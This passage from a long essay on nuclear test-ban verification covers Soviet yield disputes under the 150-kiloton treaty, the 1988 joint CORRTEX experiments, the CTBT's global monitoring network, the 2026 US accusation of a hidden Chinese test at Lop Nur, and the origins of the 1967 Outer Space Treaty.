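Even constants from the right region leave considerable room for error, because small changes in them can greatly alter the estimated yield. For Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the disputed tests took place, *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives 4.48 and 0.79. With those values, a magnitude of 6.1 corresponds to about 112 kilotons instead of 158. The comparison is rough because this formula is meant for magnitudes with their own station corrections.

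### The charges of cheating

In 1976 the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began to report yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the Nevada formula needed a correction for Soviet tests, but it chose one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating a Soviet explosion. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that the US government subtracted 0.2 from each Soviet magnitude and that the right figure for Semipalatinsk was about 0.45.

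For the explosion of magnitude 6.1, the choice of correction makes the difference between a gross violation and a lawful test.

| Method | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nevada constants, no correction | 490 kilotons |
| Nevada constants, correction of 0.2 | 280 kilotons |
| Nevada constants, correction of 0.45 | 140 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk constants | 158 kilotons |

The Longshot explosion, at a US site where the yield was known, had shown the need for a correction more than a decade before the Carter administration. Critics of the treaty nevertheless thought that even the small correction was a political favour to Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accuses the Carter administration of using the correction to make tests of about 300 kilotons lawful instead of challenging the Soviet Union.

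Evernden and Marsh also checked the correction with surface waves, which the hot mantle under Nevada hardly weakens. For 33 Soviet tests, applying the uncorrected Nevada formula to P waves gave yields three to four times as high as surface waves did. Correcting the P-wave magnitudes by 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Arctic site, made the two methods agree. Five of the largest tests still had estimated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought slight errors in the constants could explain this, but their results do not exclude small violations.

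Officials also misdescribed the random error in the estimates. The government put it at a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300. In 1987 a Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or less, and the same chance of being estimated at 600 or more. A government planning to cheat therefore could not count on its test being underestimated.

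On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test has about a one-in-five chance of appearing to be within the limit, and the chance that three such tests would all appear so is below 1 percent. The Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned this way. They expected to notice a series of violations and thought a single one would bring little military advantage, so they made a political judgment, like those of 1963, that verification was adequate.

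However, repeated tests do not reveal an error in the correction itself. If the correction is too small, every Soviet test looks too large by about the same factor, and a series of lawful tests looks like a pattern of cheating. Only tests of known yield could show whether the correction was right, and the treaty's protocol would have provided them. The US government also kept its values of *a* and *b* secret, so Soviet officials could not predict how it would judge a given explosion.

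In June 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He gave this as the administration's reason for calling Soviet violations "likely", treating the lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a violation.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In late 1985 three researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental organisation, discussed setting up their own instruments near the Nevada test site. One of them, Thomas Cochran, proposed monitoring both countries' sites so that the technology would be ready before diplomats needed it. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* quotes a letter in which Cochran called the plan a "citizen's initiative".

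The NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August and wanted the United States to join its moratorium. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that researchers from three US universities set up the first station on 9 July. By November they were running instruments at three places around the Soviet test site. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes plans to put more sensitive seismometers in boreholes about 90 metres deep, where they could detect explosions of a few tons at the test site. The NRDC expected the project's first year to cost $2.4 million.

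Soviet scientists were to help choose matching sites around the Nevada test site. The Reagan administration would let them visit only if they also watched a US nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred way to measure yields, so the NRDC went ahead with choosing the sites without the visits.

In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan. Two charges of 9 tons produced magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, while one of 20 tons produced only 2.7, according to Khalturin and colleagues. The 20-ton explosion had blown out of the ground, which shows how much the signal depends on how a charge is buried.

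The US government could have built on this work. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union under the US Geological Survey. Soviet officials seemed willing to accept them, but the White House refused. That same year a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet yields. In 1988 a consortium of US universities made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy and planned a network of about 20 stations.

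It is uncertain how much the scientists influenced their governments. Arms Control Wonk credits the NRDC with prompting the official joint experiments, arguing that the administration could not stay out once private citizens had offered to resolve its doubts. But according to the NRDC's 1986 report, Reagan had invited Soviet experts to a US test in April of that year, before the agreement with the Academy. The project did show that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments near its test site, which US negotiators in the 1970s had thought unlikely.

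### The Joint Verification Experiment

Formal talks on new verification rules began in November 1987. The two governments decided to try their methods on real explosions first, and at the Moscow summit in May 1988 they agreed on one test at each country's site. In *Joint Verification Experiment*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that weapons scientists from both countries had come to Geneva to help the diplomats resolve the dispute. It was the first time the two countries' weapons laboratory scientists had worked together.

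The US method was called CORRTEX. Workers drilled a second hole about ten metres from the one that held the nuclear device and lowered an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. A recorder at the surface measured how fast the cable shortened, and analysts calculated the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. Soviet scientists had a similar system.

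The Reagan administration called this a direct measurement and expected it to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, or about 30 percent. Van der Vink and Paine object that it estimates yield indirectly, from the movement of rock, as seismology does. For a test near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between cable and device changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which part of the recording is used. For a US test of 62 kilotons in granite, one stretch gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons and a shorter one gave 60 kilotons.

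The first test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. Several dozen Soviet scientists attended, and cables ran down both the main hole and the second one. According to press reports, the CORRTEX readings were 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which it said was the planned yield. US officials had dismissed this kind of seismic evidence. If 140 was the true yield, CORRTEX was 11 to 16 percent too high, well within its stated error. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the treaty, which meant asking others to allow for measurement error, as Soviet officials had asked for their own tests.

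On 14 September the two sides repeated the experiment near Semipalatinsk, where US scientists measured a Soviet explosion. The White House said the same day that the two tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive" (Reagan Library, 1988).

The visitors learned the yield of a particular test and saw how the host prepared it. They needed accurate information on the rock and the device's position. Because the CORRTEX cable ran through a separate hole, they did not need access to the device. Accuracy and secrecy were in some tension, because the shape of the container, the materials inside it and the position of the device within it can all distort the reading.

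In June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect, the two governments also exchanged data on earlier tests. The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past Soviet explosions. The US government refused to publish them or the yield of the Soviet joint test. According to Cochran's sworn testimony, a Soviet deputy foreign minister said that Moscow had proposed making the data from the joint tests public. A former US ambassador to the talks replied that the two sides had never agreed on this.

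Outside scientists therefore had to rely on yields that Soviet researchers published in a journal in 1989. Ringdal (1989) began comparing these yields with records from a seismic array in Norway. For four recent tests, van der Vink and Paine find that distant seismic readings matched the published yields to within 30 percent, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. The sample is small, and the withheld data would have more than doubled it.

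### The protocols of 1990

On 1 June 1990 President George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new protocols to the treaties of 1974 and 1976. The protocols required each side to announce its tests in advance and to allow more monitoring of tests with higher planned yields.

| Planned yield of a weapons test | What the other side may do |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | Inspect the site and collect geological data |
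| Above 50 kilotons | Also measure the shock wave on site and record the test at seismic stations inside the testing country |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) explains why the lower triggers helped to enforce the higher limit. Before the protocols, a state could have hidden a 300-kiloton test by making it look half as large. Under the protocols, it also had to keep inspectors away, which meant making the test look like about 35 kilotons, nearly nine times smaller. According to the committee, this would require a huge cavity that would take years and hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and the other side might still find it.

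Other rules protected the host. US officials could escort Soviet visitors at all times, restrict their travel and contacts, and search their baggage and equipment. The protocol also required "anti-intrusiveness devices" to keep the monitoring equipment from collecting design secrets. The committee still warned that Soviet intelligence might exploit the visits, and noted that the executive branch had not finished assessing this risk.

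By then the government had lowered its estimates of past Soviet yields because it had better knowledge of the geology, new methods of analysis and on-site measurements. The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation since 1976. It could not rule out a few slight ones but doubted they would have had a military purpose. The Senate approved the two treaties by 98 votes to none in September 1990, and they entered into force on 11 December.

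The Soviet Union monitored two US tests under the new rules. The United States had no Soviet tests to monitor, because the last one had taken place on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

### Whether data or politics settled the matter

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used doubts about the 150-kiloton limit to delay a complete ban, and that measurement was never the main issue. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it needs a hole beside a declared explosion and so cannot find a secret one. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban inside the government regarded these limitations as "virtues". The Office of Technology Assessment concluded the same year that well-calibrated seismic methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX. Administration witnesses called the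 office's study flawed but gave Congress no technical evidence when asked.

Paine worked for the NRDC, which campaigned for a test ban, and officials involved in the talks saw matters differently. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, the chief US negotiator, Paul Robinson, described the joint tests as a chance to "try before buy" and attributed the unanimous Senate vote to strong verification. The government could not tell whether the Soviet Union had broken the limit, and the Senate committee thought this was reason enough to negotiate stricter rules.

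Politics explains the delay better than a lack of scientific knowledge does. Seismologists had shown by the early 1970s that Soviet tests needed a correction, and the original protocol already provided for the known yields needed to determine its size. Carter gave up those data when he set the treaty aside to seek a complete ban, and the Reagan administration also left them unused. The joint measurements still affected the politics by giving senators who had distrusted the treaty a reason to vote for it. The same difficulty could arise with compute thresholds for AI, which Baker discusses as a possible trigger for safety audits, if rivals agree on a number before they agree on how to measure it.

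## The comprehensive test ban and its global monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. It has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates and shares data with member governments. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Its data cannot show what caused much smaller events, and the United States and China have disagreed about one such event since February 2026.

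### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic records. The group's mandate allowed it to design and test a monitoring system but not to judge whether the system was good enough to verify a ban, a political question that governments kept for themselves. Scientists from the two blocs and from neutral countries could therefore go on working together in the 1980s, while the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of testing above the 150-kiloton limit. Ringdal, who compared Soviet yields with Norwegian seismic records, was the group's scientific secretary.

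The group's first report, in 1978, proposed linking about 50 existing stations to international data centres. Three large trials followed. The first, in late 1984, involved 75 stations in 37 countries. Staff at each station measured when seismic waves arrived and how strong they were, and sent the figures over the weather services' communications network. Analysts elsewhere had to accept these measurements as they were. In the second trial, in 1991, countries also exchanged the recordings themselves so that others could repeat the measurements. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington compiled lists of events. The last trial began in January 1995, with stations sending their recordings continuously to a single centre near Washington.

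Negotiations on the treaty had opened a year earlier, and the diplomats adopted much of this system. They could examine results from a network that was already running, unlike the experts of 1958, whose network was never built.

### The network and its data

The treaty provides for 337 facilities in 89 countries and lists the location of each. Of these, 321 are monitoring stations and 16 are laboratories that analyse radioactive samples.

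| Method | Stations | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Vibrations in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive dust and, at half of them, radioactive gas |

The 170 seismic stations happen to match the number the experts settled on in 1958. The treaty organisation in Vienna that runs the network reports that 307 of the 337 facilities were certified and operating in February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026).

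*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the organisation finds seismic events. Software at the data centre in Vienna divides the average signal at a station over a short period by the average over a longer one. A jump in this ratio suggests that a wave has arrived. The software then searches for a time and place that would explain the arrivals at several stations. Analysts check the result and find events that the software missed, which make up about 40 percent of the final bulletin. Many stations are arrays, or groups of sensors whose signals the software combines. This partly cancels random noise, so an array of 16 sensors is in theory four times as sensitive as a single sensor.

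Member governments can obtain the bulletins and the original recordings. The treaty leaves it to the members, not the organisation, to judge whether a country has broken it. Few outsiders could check the US accusations of the 1980s, but any member government can repeat another's analysis of this network's data, even if it has no seismic stations of its own.

### A North Korean test, from signal to finding

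On 12 February 2013, at 02:57:51 Universal Time, the ground shook at North Korea's test site. Ninety-four of the network's seismic stations and two of its infrasound stations recorded the event. Member governments received the first automatic estimates of its time, place and magnitude just over an hour later, before North Korea announced that it had carried out a nuclear test. After review, analysts put the magnitude at 4.9 and found that the location closely matched those of the North Korean tests of 2006 and 2009.

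The magnitude gives only a rough estimate of the yield. The formula for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk gives about 4 kilotons, and the formula for Nevada gives about 16. North Korea has not released reliable yields that could be used to work out a formula for its own site.

Seismic waves could show that an explosion had taken place, but not that it was nuclear. Evidence of that came eight weeks later, on 8 and 9 April, when a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, collected two radioactive forms of xenon gas. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity in about five days and xenon-131m in about twelve, so the ratio between them can be used to estimate when they formed. The ratio indicated nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier, which fitted the date of the test. Weather models showed that the gas could have come from the test site.

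The organisation published this finding on 23 April. The gas did not show whether the bomb contained uranium or plutonium. Such gas may not leak from every test, and the network had found none after the 2009 test.

### Why the treaty is not in force

The treaty cannot enter into force until it is ratified by all 44 states named in an annex, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. The rule was supposed to ensure that no important state stayed outside, but it gives each of the 44 a veto. India thought the rule was meant to force it to sign and blocked the treaty in Geneva. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it by 158 votes to 3, as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recounts.

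By November 2026 the treaty had 188 signatories. A 179th country had recently ratified it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force have not done so, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Nuclear Testing* (2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

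The United States was the first country to sign the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, says senators doubted that the US arsenal would stay safe and reliable without tests and doubted that the ban could be verified in Russia and China.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, when its officials said they wanted parity with the United States. Russia remains a signatory and has kept its national laws on carrying out the treaty. The withdrawal raised the number of ratifications still needed for the treaty to enter into force from eight to nine. It had little effect on Russia's legal duty not to test, because the treaty was not in force and a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it takes effect.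 The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) notes that in 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council stated that a nuclear test would do so. The political effect was larger, since Russian officials warned that they were ready to resume testing if the United States did.

The most serious practical consequence of the delay is that nobody can demand an on-site inspection, because the council that would approve one will not exist until the treaty enters into force. Any member could then request an inspection on the basis of the network's data, its own national technical means or both. The council's 51 members would decide within 96 hours, and approval would need 30 votes. This procedure is a compromise between the positions of 1958, when one side wanted automatic inspections and the other wanted a veto. Up to 40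 inspectors could search as much as 1,000 square kilometres, twice the area in the US proposal of 1963. The organisation rehearsed a full inspection in Jordan in 2014.

### How widely states observe the ban

Underground nuclear tests took place about once a week during the Cold War but have almost entirely stopped. No country except North Korea is known to have conducted one since 1998. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) gives most of these dates.

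| State | Last known nuclear test |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1990 |
| United Kingdom | 1991 |
| United States | 1992 |
| France and China | 1996 |
| India and Pakistan | 1998 |
| North Korea | 2017 |

All these states have at some point declared a testing moratorium, except Israel, which is left out here because it does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. These moratoriums have lasted much longer than the one of 1958.

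One reason is that the largest nuclear powers have more to lose than to gain from testing. SWP counts 1,054 US tests, 715 Soviet ones and 45 Chinese ones, so China would learn the most if everyone resumed testing. The United States uses data from its past tests in computer simulations and checks the simulations with laboratory experiments. Since 1996 the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year that the country has no technical need to test.

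Support among other governments is also strong. In October 2025, 168 countries, including Russia and China, voted at the United Nations for a resolution supporting the treaty and the moratorium. Three abstained. The United States cast the only vote against, the first time it had opposed this annual resolution, and explained that it was not seeking to ratify the treaty.

The record shows that states have given up explosions large enough for others to detect, but it is harder to know whether they have also given up the smallest ones. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, but the five original nuclear powers agreed that it bans any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, or "supercritical", chain reaction. In a permitted "subcritical" experiment, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, and the chain reaction dies out. The United States has carried out 34 of these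 experiments since 1992. According to SWP, each releases nuclear energy equal to about a tenth of a milligram of TNT.

The CTBT's zero-yield limit closes loopholes, but a state cannot tell from seismic stations alone whether a rival's test stayed just within the limit or slightly exceeded it. In either case, the only signal detectable from a distance may come from the ordinary explosives.

### The dispute over Lop Nur

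On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means muffling the explosion in an underground cavity, and that it had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. The US had earlier expressed concern in reports about activity at Lop Nur, China's former test site in the north-west, but DiNanno's statement was the first direct accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

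The same day, Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation (CTBTO), said its network had recorded nothing resembling a nuclear test at the time in question. The CTBTO added that its stations can detect tests of about 500 tons or more. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Li Song, the ambassador in Vienna, cited Floyd's statement in China's defence. However, the statement did not clear China, because the alleged test was too small for the network to identify reliably.

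On 17 February the US official Christopher Yeaw gave the time of the alleged Chinese nuclear test as 09:18 Universal Time and its magnitude as about 2.75. He named a source that others could check, the test-ban network's station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan. Later that month he told the Geneva conference that the signal came from a single explosion at Lop Nur and did not look like mining or an earthquake. He declined to tell NPR whether the United States had further intelligence (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

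Floyd issued a new statement the same day, 17 February. At 09:18 the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". They were far below 500 tons, so the organisation could not confidently assess their cause "with this data alone". He added that the treaty provides ways to resolve such disputes, but only once it is in force.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal in its own analysis two days later. The signal's compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the ground sideways. This pattern is typical of explosions, but NORSAR warned, in findings that Liang quotes, that earthquakes can also show it, especially when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. NORSAR could not determine exactly where the signal originated and concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation".

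The US government puts the apparent yield at 10 tons. For magnitude 2.75, the formulas for Semipalatinsk and Nevada give 5 and 36 tons respectively when extrapolated far below the yields they were derived from, so the US figure is plausible if the event was an explosion. But a chemical explosion can be just as strong, and the two 9-ton chemical charges set off in Kazakhstan in 1987 produced slightly higher magnitudes than this event.

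If China muffled, or "decoupled", a nuclear test, the test's real yield would have been larger than its apparent yield. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which estimates that decoupling once reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70 in a salt dome but would reduce it by a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. China's known tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock.

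| Assumption about the 2020 event | Yield |
|---|---|
| No decoupling | 10 tons |
| Decoupling in hard rock, factor of 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tons |
| Decoupling in salt, factor of 70 | 700 tons |

Such a test would need a large but feasible cavity. Kitov estimates that a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres could hide a one-kiloton explosion. If the required volume grows in proportion to the yield, an explosion of 200 to 400 tons would need a radius of about 12 to 15 metres. Radioactive gas could still escape through cracks in the rock and reveal the test.

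The yield also determines what China could have learned. According to the academy's study, tests below 100 tons can help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton can also help improve designs. China has reason to want such data because it has tested rarely and is expanding its arsenal.

SWP argues that the accusation should be taken seriously, partly because a collapsing cavity could explain the second signal. A collapse should occur at the same place as the explosion, but the organisation's estimated locations for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. The signals were so weak, however, that the locations may be wrong by more than that. Rusten adds that both locations are more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site, although Yeaw placed the event inside it.

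SWP also reasons that 200 to 400 tons would be too much for a permitted experiment, so a nuclear test is likely. But that yield already assumes decoupling, which is part of what the United States needs to prove. SWP adds that if China does not respond openly, there would be strong grounds for concluding that it tested. US officials reasoned similarly about Soviet yields in 1988.

Other evidence has not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez found in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that satellite images neither support nor disprove the accusation. China has dug tunnels and built roads at Lop Nur, but the United States and Russia have also expanded their own test sites. The Polish research institute PISM noted in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (February 2026) that no other government had confirmed the accusation.

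Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020, covering an area of roughly 750 by 780 kilometres around Lop Nur. He used a more sensitive method that looks for signals resembling those of earlier events in the same place. The official bulletin contained one event, which was much too strong to be the alleged test and more than an hour too late. Kitov's method produced 30 events, which analysts had not yet reviewed. Most occurred during the working day, which suggests mining and other industry. He did not identify any of them as the alleged test. The bulletin for this region is complete only above about magnitude 4, so an event of magnitude 2.75 would be among the many small ones that analysts do not normally examine.

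Better seismology can therefore find smaller events without showing whether they were nuclear. A timely inspection might have shown whether this one was, but the treaty limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres across, so one inspection could not have covered both of the organisation's estimated locations. After more than six years, the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors would look for have decayed, and inspectors would probably need to know where to drill for longer-lasting debris.

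### The threat to test "on an equal basis"

The accusation came a few months after President Donald Trump threatened to resume testing. At the end of October 2025 he wrote that he had instructed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion.

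It was unclear what Trump meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy is responsible for explosive tests, while the military regularly tests missiles. Vice President J. D. Vance said an arsenal sometimes has to be tested to make sure it works. Within days, the energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin nevertheless ordered his officials to develop options for resuming Russian tests. His spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States tested first. Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

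Each government now links its own restraint to that of the others. The US moratorium allows a return to testing if another state tests, and Russia has promised to test if the United States does. As in the trust dilemma, a moratorium can hold if each state expects the others to keep it. An accusation, even a false one, can destroy that confidence and end the moratorium. A hidden 10-ton test would affect the military balance less than a US decision to respond with larger tests, after which Russia and China could test openly.

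A US return to testing might give other countries more warning than the one day they had in 1961. SWP cites a directive under which a simple test would take six to ten months to prepare, a fully instrumented test 24 to 36 months, and tests for a new weapon up to five years. Satellites could detect some of these preparations, but new tunnels may also be for permitted experiments.

As of November 2026, no government had openly resumed explosive tests. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a US group that supports the treaty, said in September that the Trump administration had taken no active steps to resume them that year. He believed the White House was still exploring its options.

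US officials have also begun to attack the ban itself. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that in October the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Yeaw argued at the mission's event that the network cannot verify a limit of zero yield. He was right about the smallest tests, but the network can detect the larger ones that are most useful for developing weapons, and the known nuclear powers had all stopped those by 2018. The lack of inspections is also part of the problem he described, and the United States is one of the nine states holding them up.

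### Proposals for openness at test sites

Governments could agree to visits without waiting for the treaty. In 2005, non-governmental experts proposed confidence-building measures at the test sites, but some states considered the proposal premature. In 2023, Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another use radiation detectors to observe their subcritical experiments.

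The detectors would count neutrons, which a chain reaction releases in large numbers. Rusten explains that standard neutron detectors could show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining reaction. US laboratories have studied how to install them at their underground site in Nevada. The visitors need to know only whether such a reaction occurred, but detailed readings could reveal something about the design. As with the measurements of 1988, the two sides would have to agree on equipment that shows whether the reaction occurred and reveals little else.

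Like CORRTEX, the cable method of the 1980s, such a visit could clear a declared experiment but could not find a secret one in another tunnel. It also would not reveal what happened in 2020. SWP suggests broader steps, including sharing more data from monitoring stations and announcing civilian underground explosions in advance. Announcements would help analysts explain some of the small events that Kitov found.

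The United States has also set off explosions that look suspicious. In 2023 and 2024, it detonated chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, and Russia questioned what it was doing. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes another such experiment. Unless foreign observers can visit, other states must rely on the US government's word that these explosions were chemical.

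Governments have made little progress. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four original nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. On 1 May 2026, France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed talks among the five on detecting tests of any yield. On 6 October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal visits with China. According to CNN, China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories instead. Senior Chinese officials denied this three days later. Officials from the five powers met in New York that week, but none of the governments has disclosed what they discussed.

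## The Outer Space Treaty of 1967

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which the Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allows even though it forbids nuclear explosions in space. The 1967 treaty also bars states from claiming territory in space, makes governments responsible for what their companies do there, and requires a state to consult others before doing anything that might disrupt their activities. By March 2024 it had 115 parties, including all the major spacefaring countries, according to the United Nations' *International Space Law Explained*. Most of its rules first appeared in UN resolutions that were not legally binding, and no international body checks whether states follow them.

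### Starfish Prime

On the night of 8 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1,400-kiloton weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Its planners wanted to learn whether nuclear explosions in space could disable missiles and satellites. In Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, the explosion knocked out hundreds of street lamps and set off burglar alarms, as Buono (2025) recounts in *The Province of All Mankind*.

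The explosion did more lasting damage in orbit. The Earth's magnetic field trapped many of the electrons it released, forming a belt of radiation around the planet. US scientists had seen the same effect on a smaller scale in secret tests in 1958. The trapped electrons damaged the solar cells of at least six satellites, including several American ones, Britain's first and a Soviet one. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, puts the number at eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit and writes that the radiation lasted five years.

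Kennedy had promised to send astronauts to the Moon and now worried that more tests might endanger them. Soviet cosmonauts condemned the explosion, although their own country had exploded two small nuclear weapons in space the year before and exploded two more, of 300 kilotons each, that October. The 1963 treaty ended nuclear tests in space.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover bombs that a state might keep in orbit and bring down on command. In 1961 Khrushchev had boasted that the Soviet Union could replace its cosmonauts with "other loads that can be directed to any place on earth".

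### From declarations to law

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bars military activity in Antarctica. In 1960 Eisenhower proposed extending its principles to space, and he insisted on verification. The Soviet Union would not agree to any limits on the use of space unless the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad.

In May 1962 Kennedy (1962) ordered officials to find a negotiating position that would protect secret US programmes and still allow work on disarmament in space. Their committee unanimously opposed a separate ban on weapons in orbit because it would not include inspections. Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every field, and told the committee to study a ban that each side would monitor by its own national technical means.

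That September Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States would not put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He said he could think of "no greater stimulus" for a Soviet programme than an American one. US leaders later repeated the pledge several times, according to a declassified paper from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. In October Kennedy approved seeking a separate ban, according to a memo by Carl Kaysen, his deputy national security adviser. The Soviet government again demanded the removal of the foreign bases.

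The Soviet Union dropped this condition after the Test Ban Treaty, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told the US official Raymond Garthoff that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspections. Garthoff replied that Washington would not ask for any. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a ban, and on 17 October the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

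Kennedy preferred a resolution to a formal agreement because it "would avoid Congressional problems", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on a meeting that month. A resolution also made the lack of verification easier to accept because, as The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* points out, the United States had no obligation to verify a statement that was not legally binding. In December the General Assembly adopted a second resolution, the Declaration of Legal Principles, which covered sovereignty, liability and consultation.

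The race to the Moon created pressure for binding rules. In early 1966 a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing there, and US officials feared that people might arrive before a treaty banned territorial claims. President Lyndon Johnson proposed such a treaty in May, and both countries submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the United Nations, later recalled that the two sides already agreed on 80 percent of the terms. Both had copied many provisions from earlier texts, some word for word.

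| Article of the treaty | Subject | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| II | No claims of sovereignty | UN resolution of 1961; Declaration of 1963 |
| IV | No nuclear weapons in orbit | Resolution 1884 of 1963 |
| IV | No military bases on the Moon | Antarctic Treaty |
| VI | Responsibility for companies | Declaration of 1963 |
| VII | Liability for damage | Declaration of 1963 |
| IX | Consultation | Declaration of 1963 |
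| XI | Information on activities | UN resolution of 1961, which asked for reports of launches |
| XII | Visits on the Moon | Antarctic Treaty |

Negotiators spent the rest of 1966 mainly on provisions the resolutions had not settled, especially visits to Moon bases. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries signed it on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it 88 to 0.

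### What the articles require

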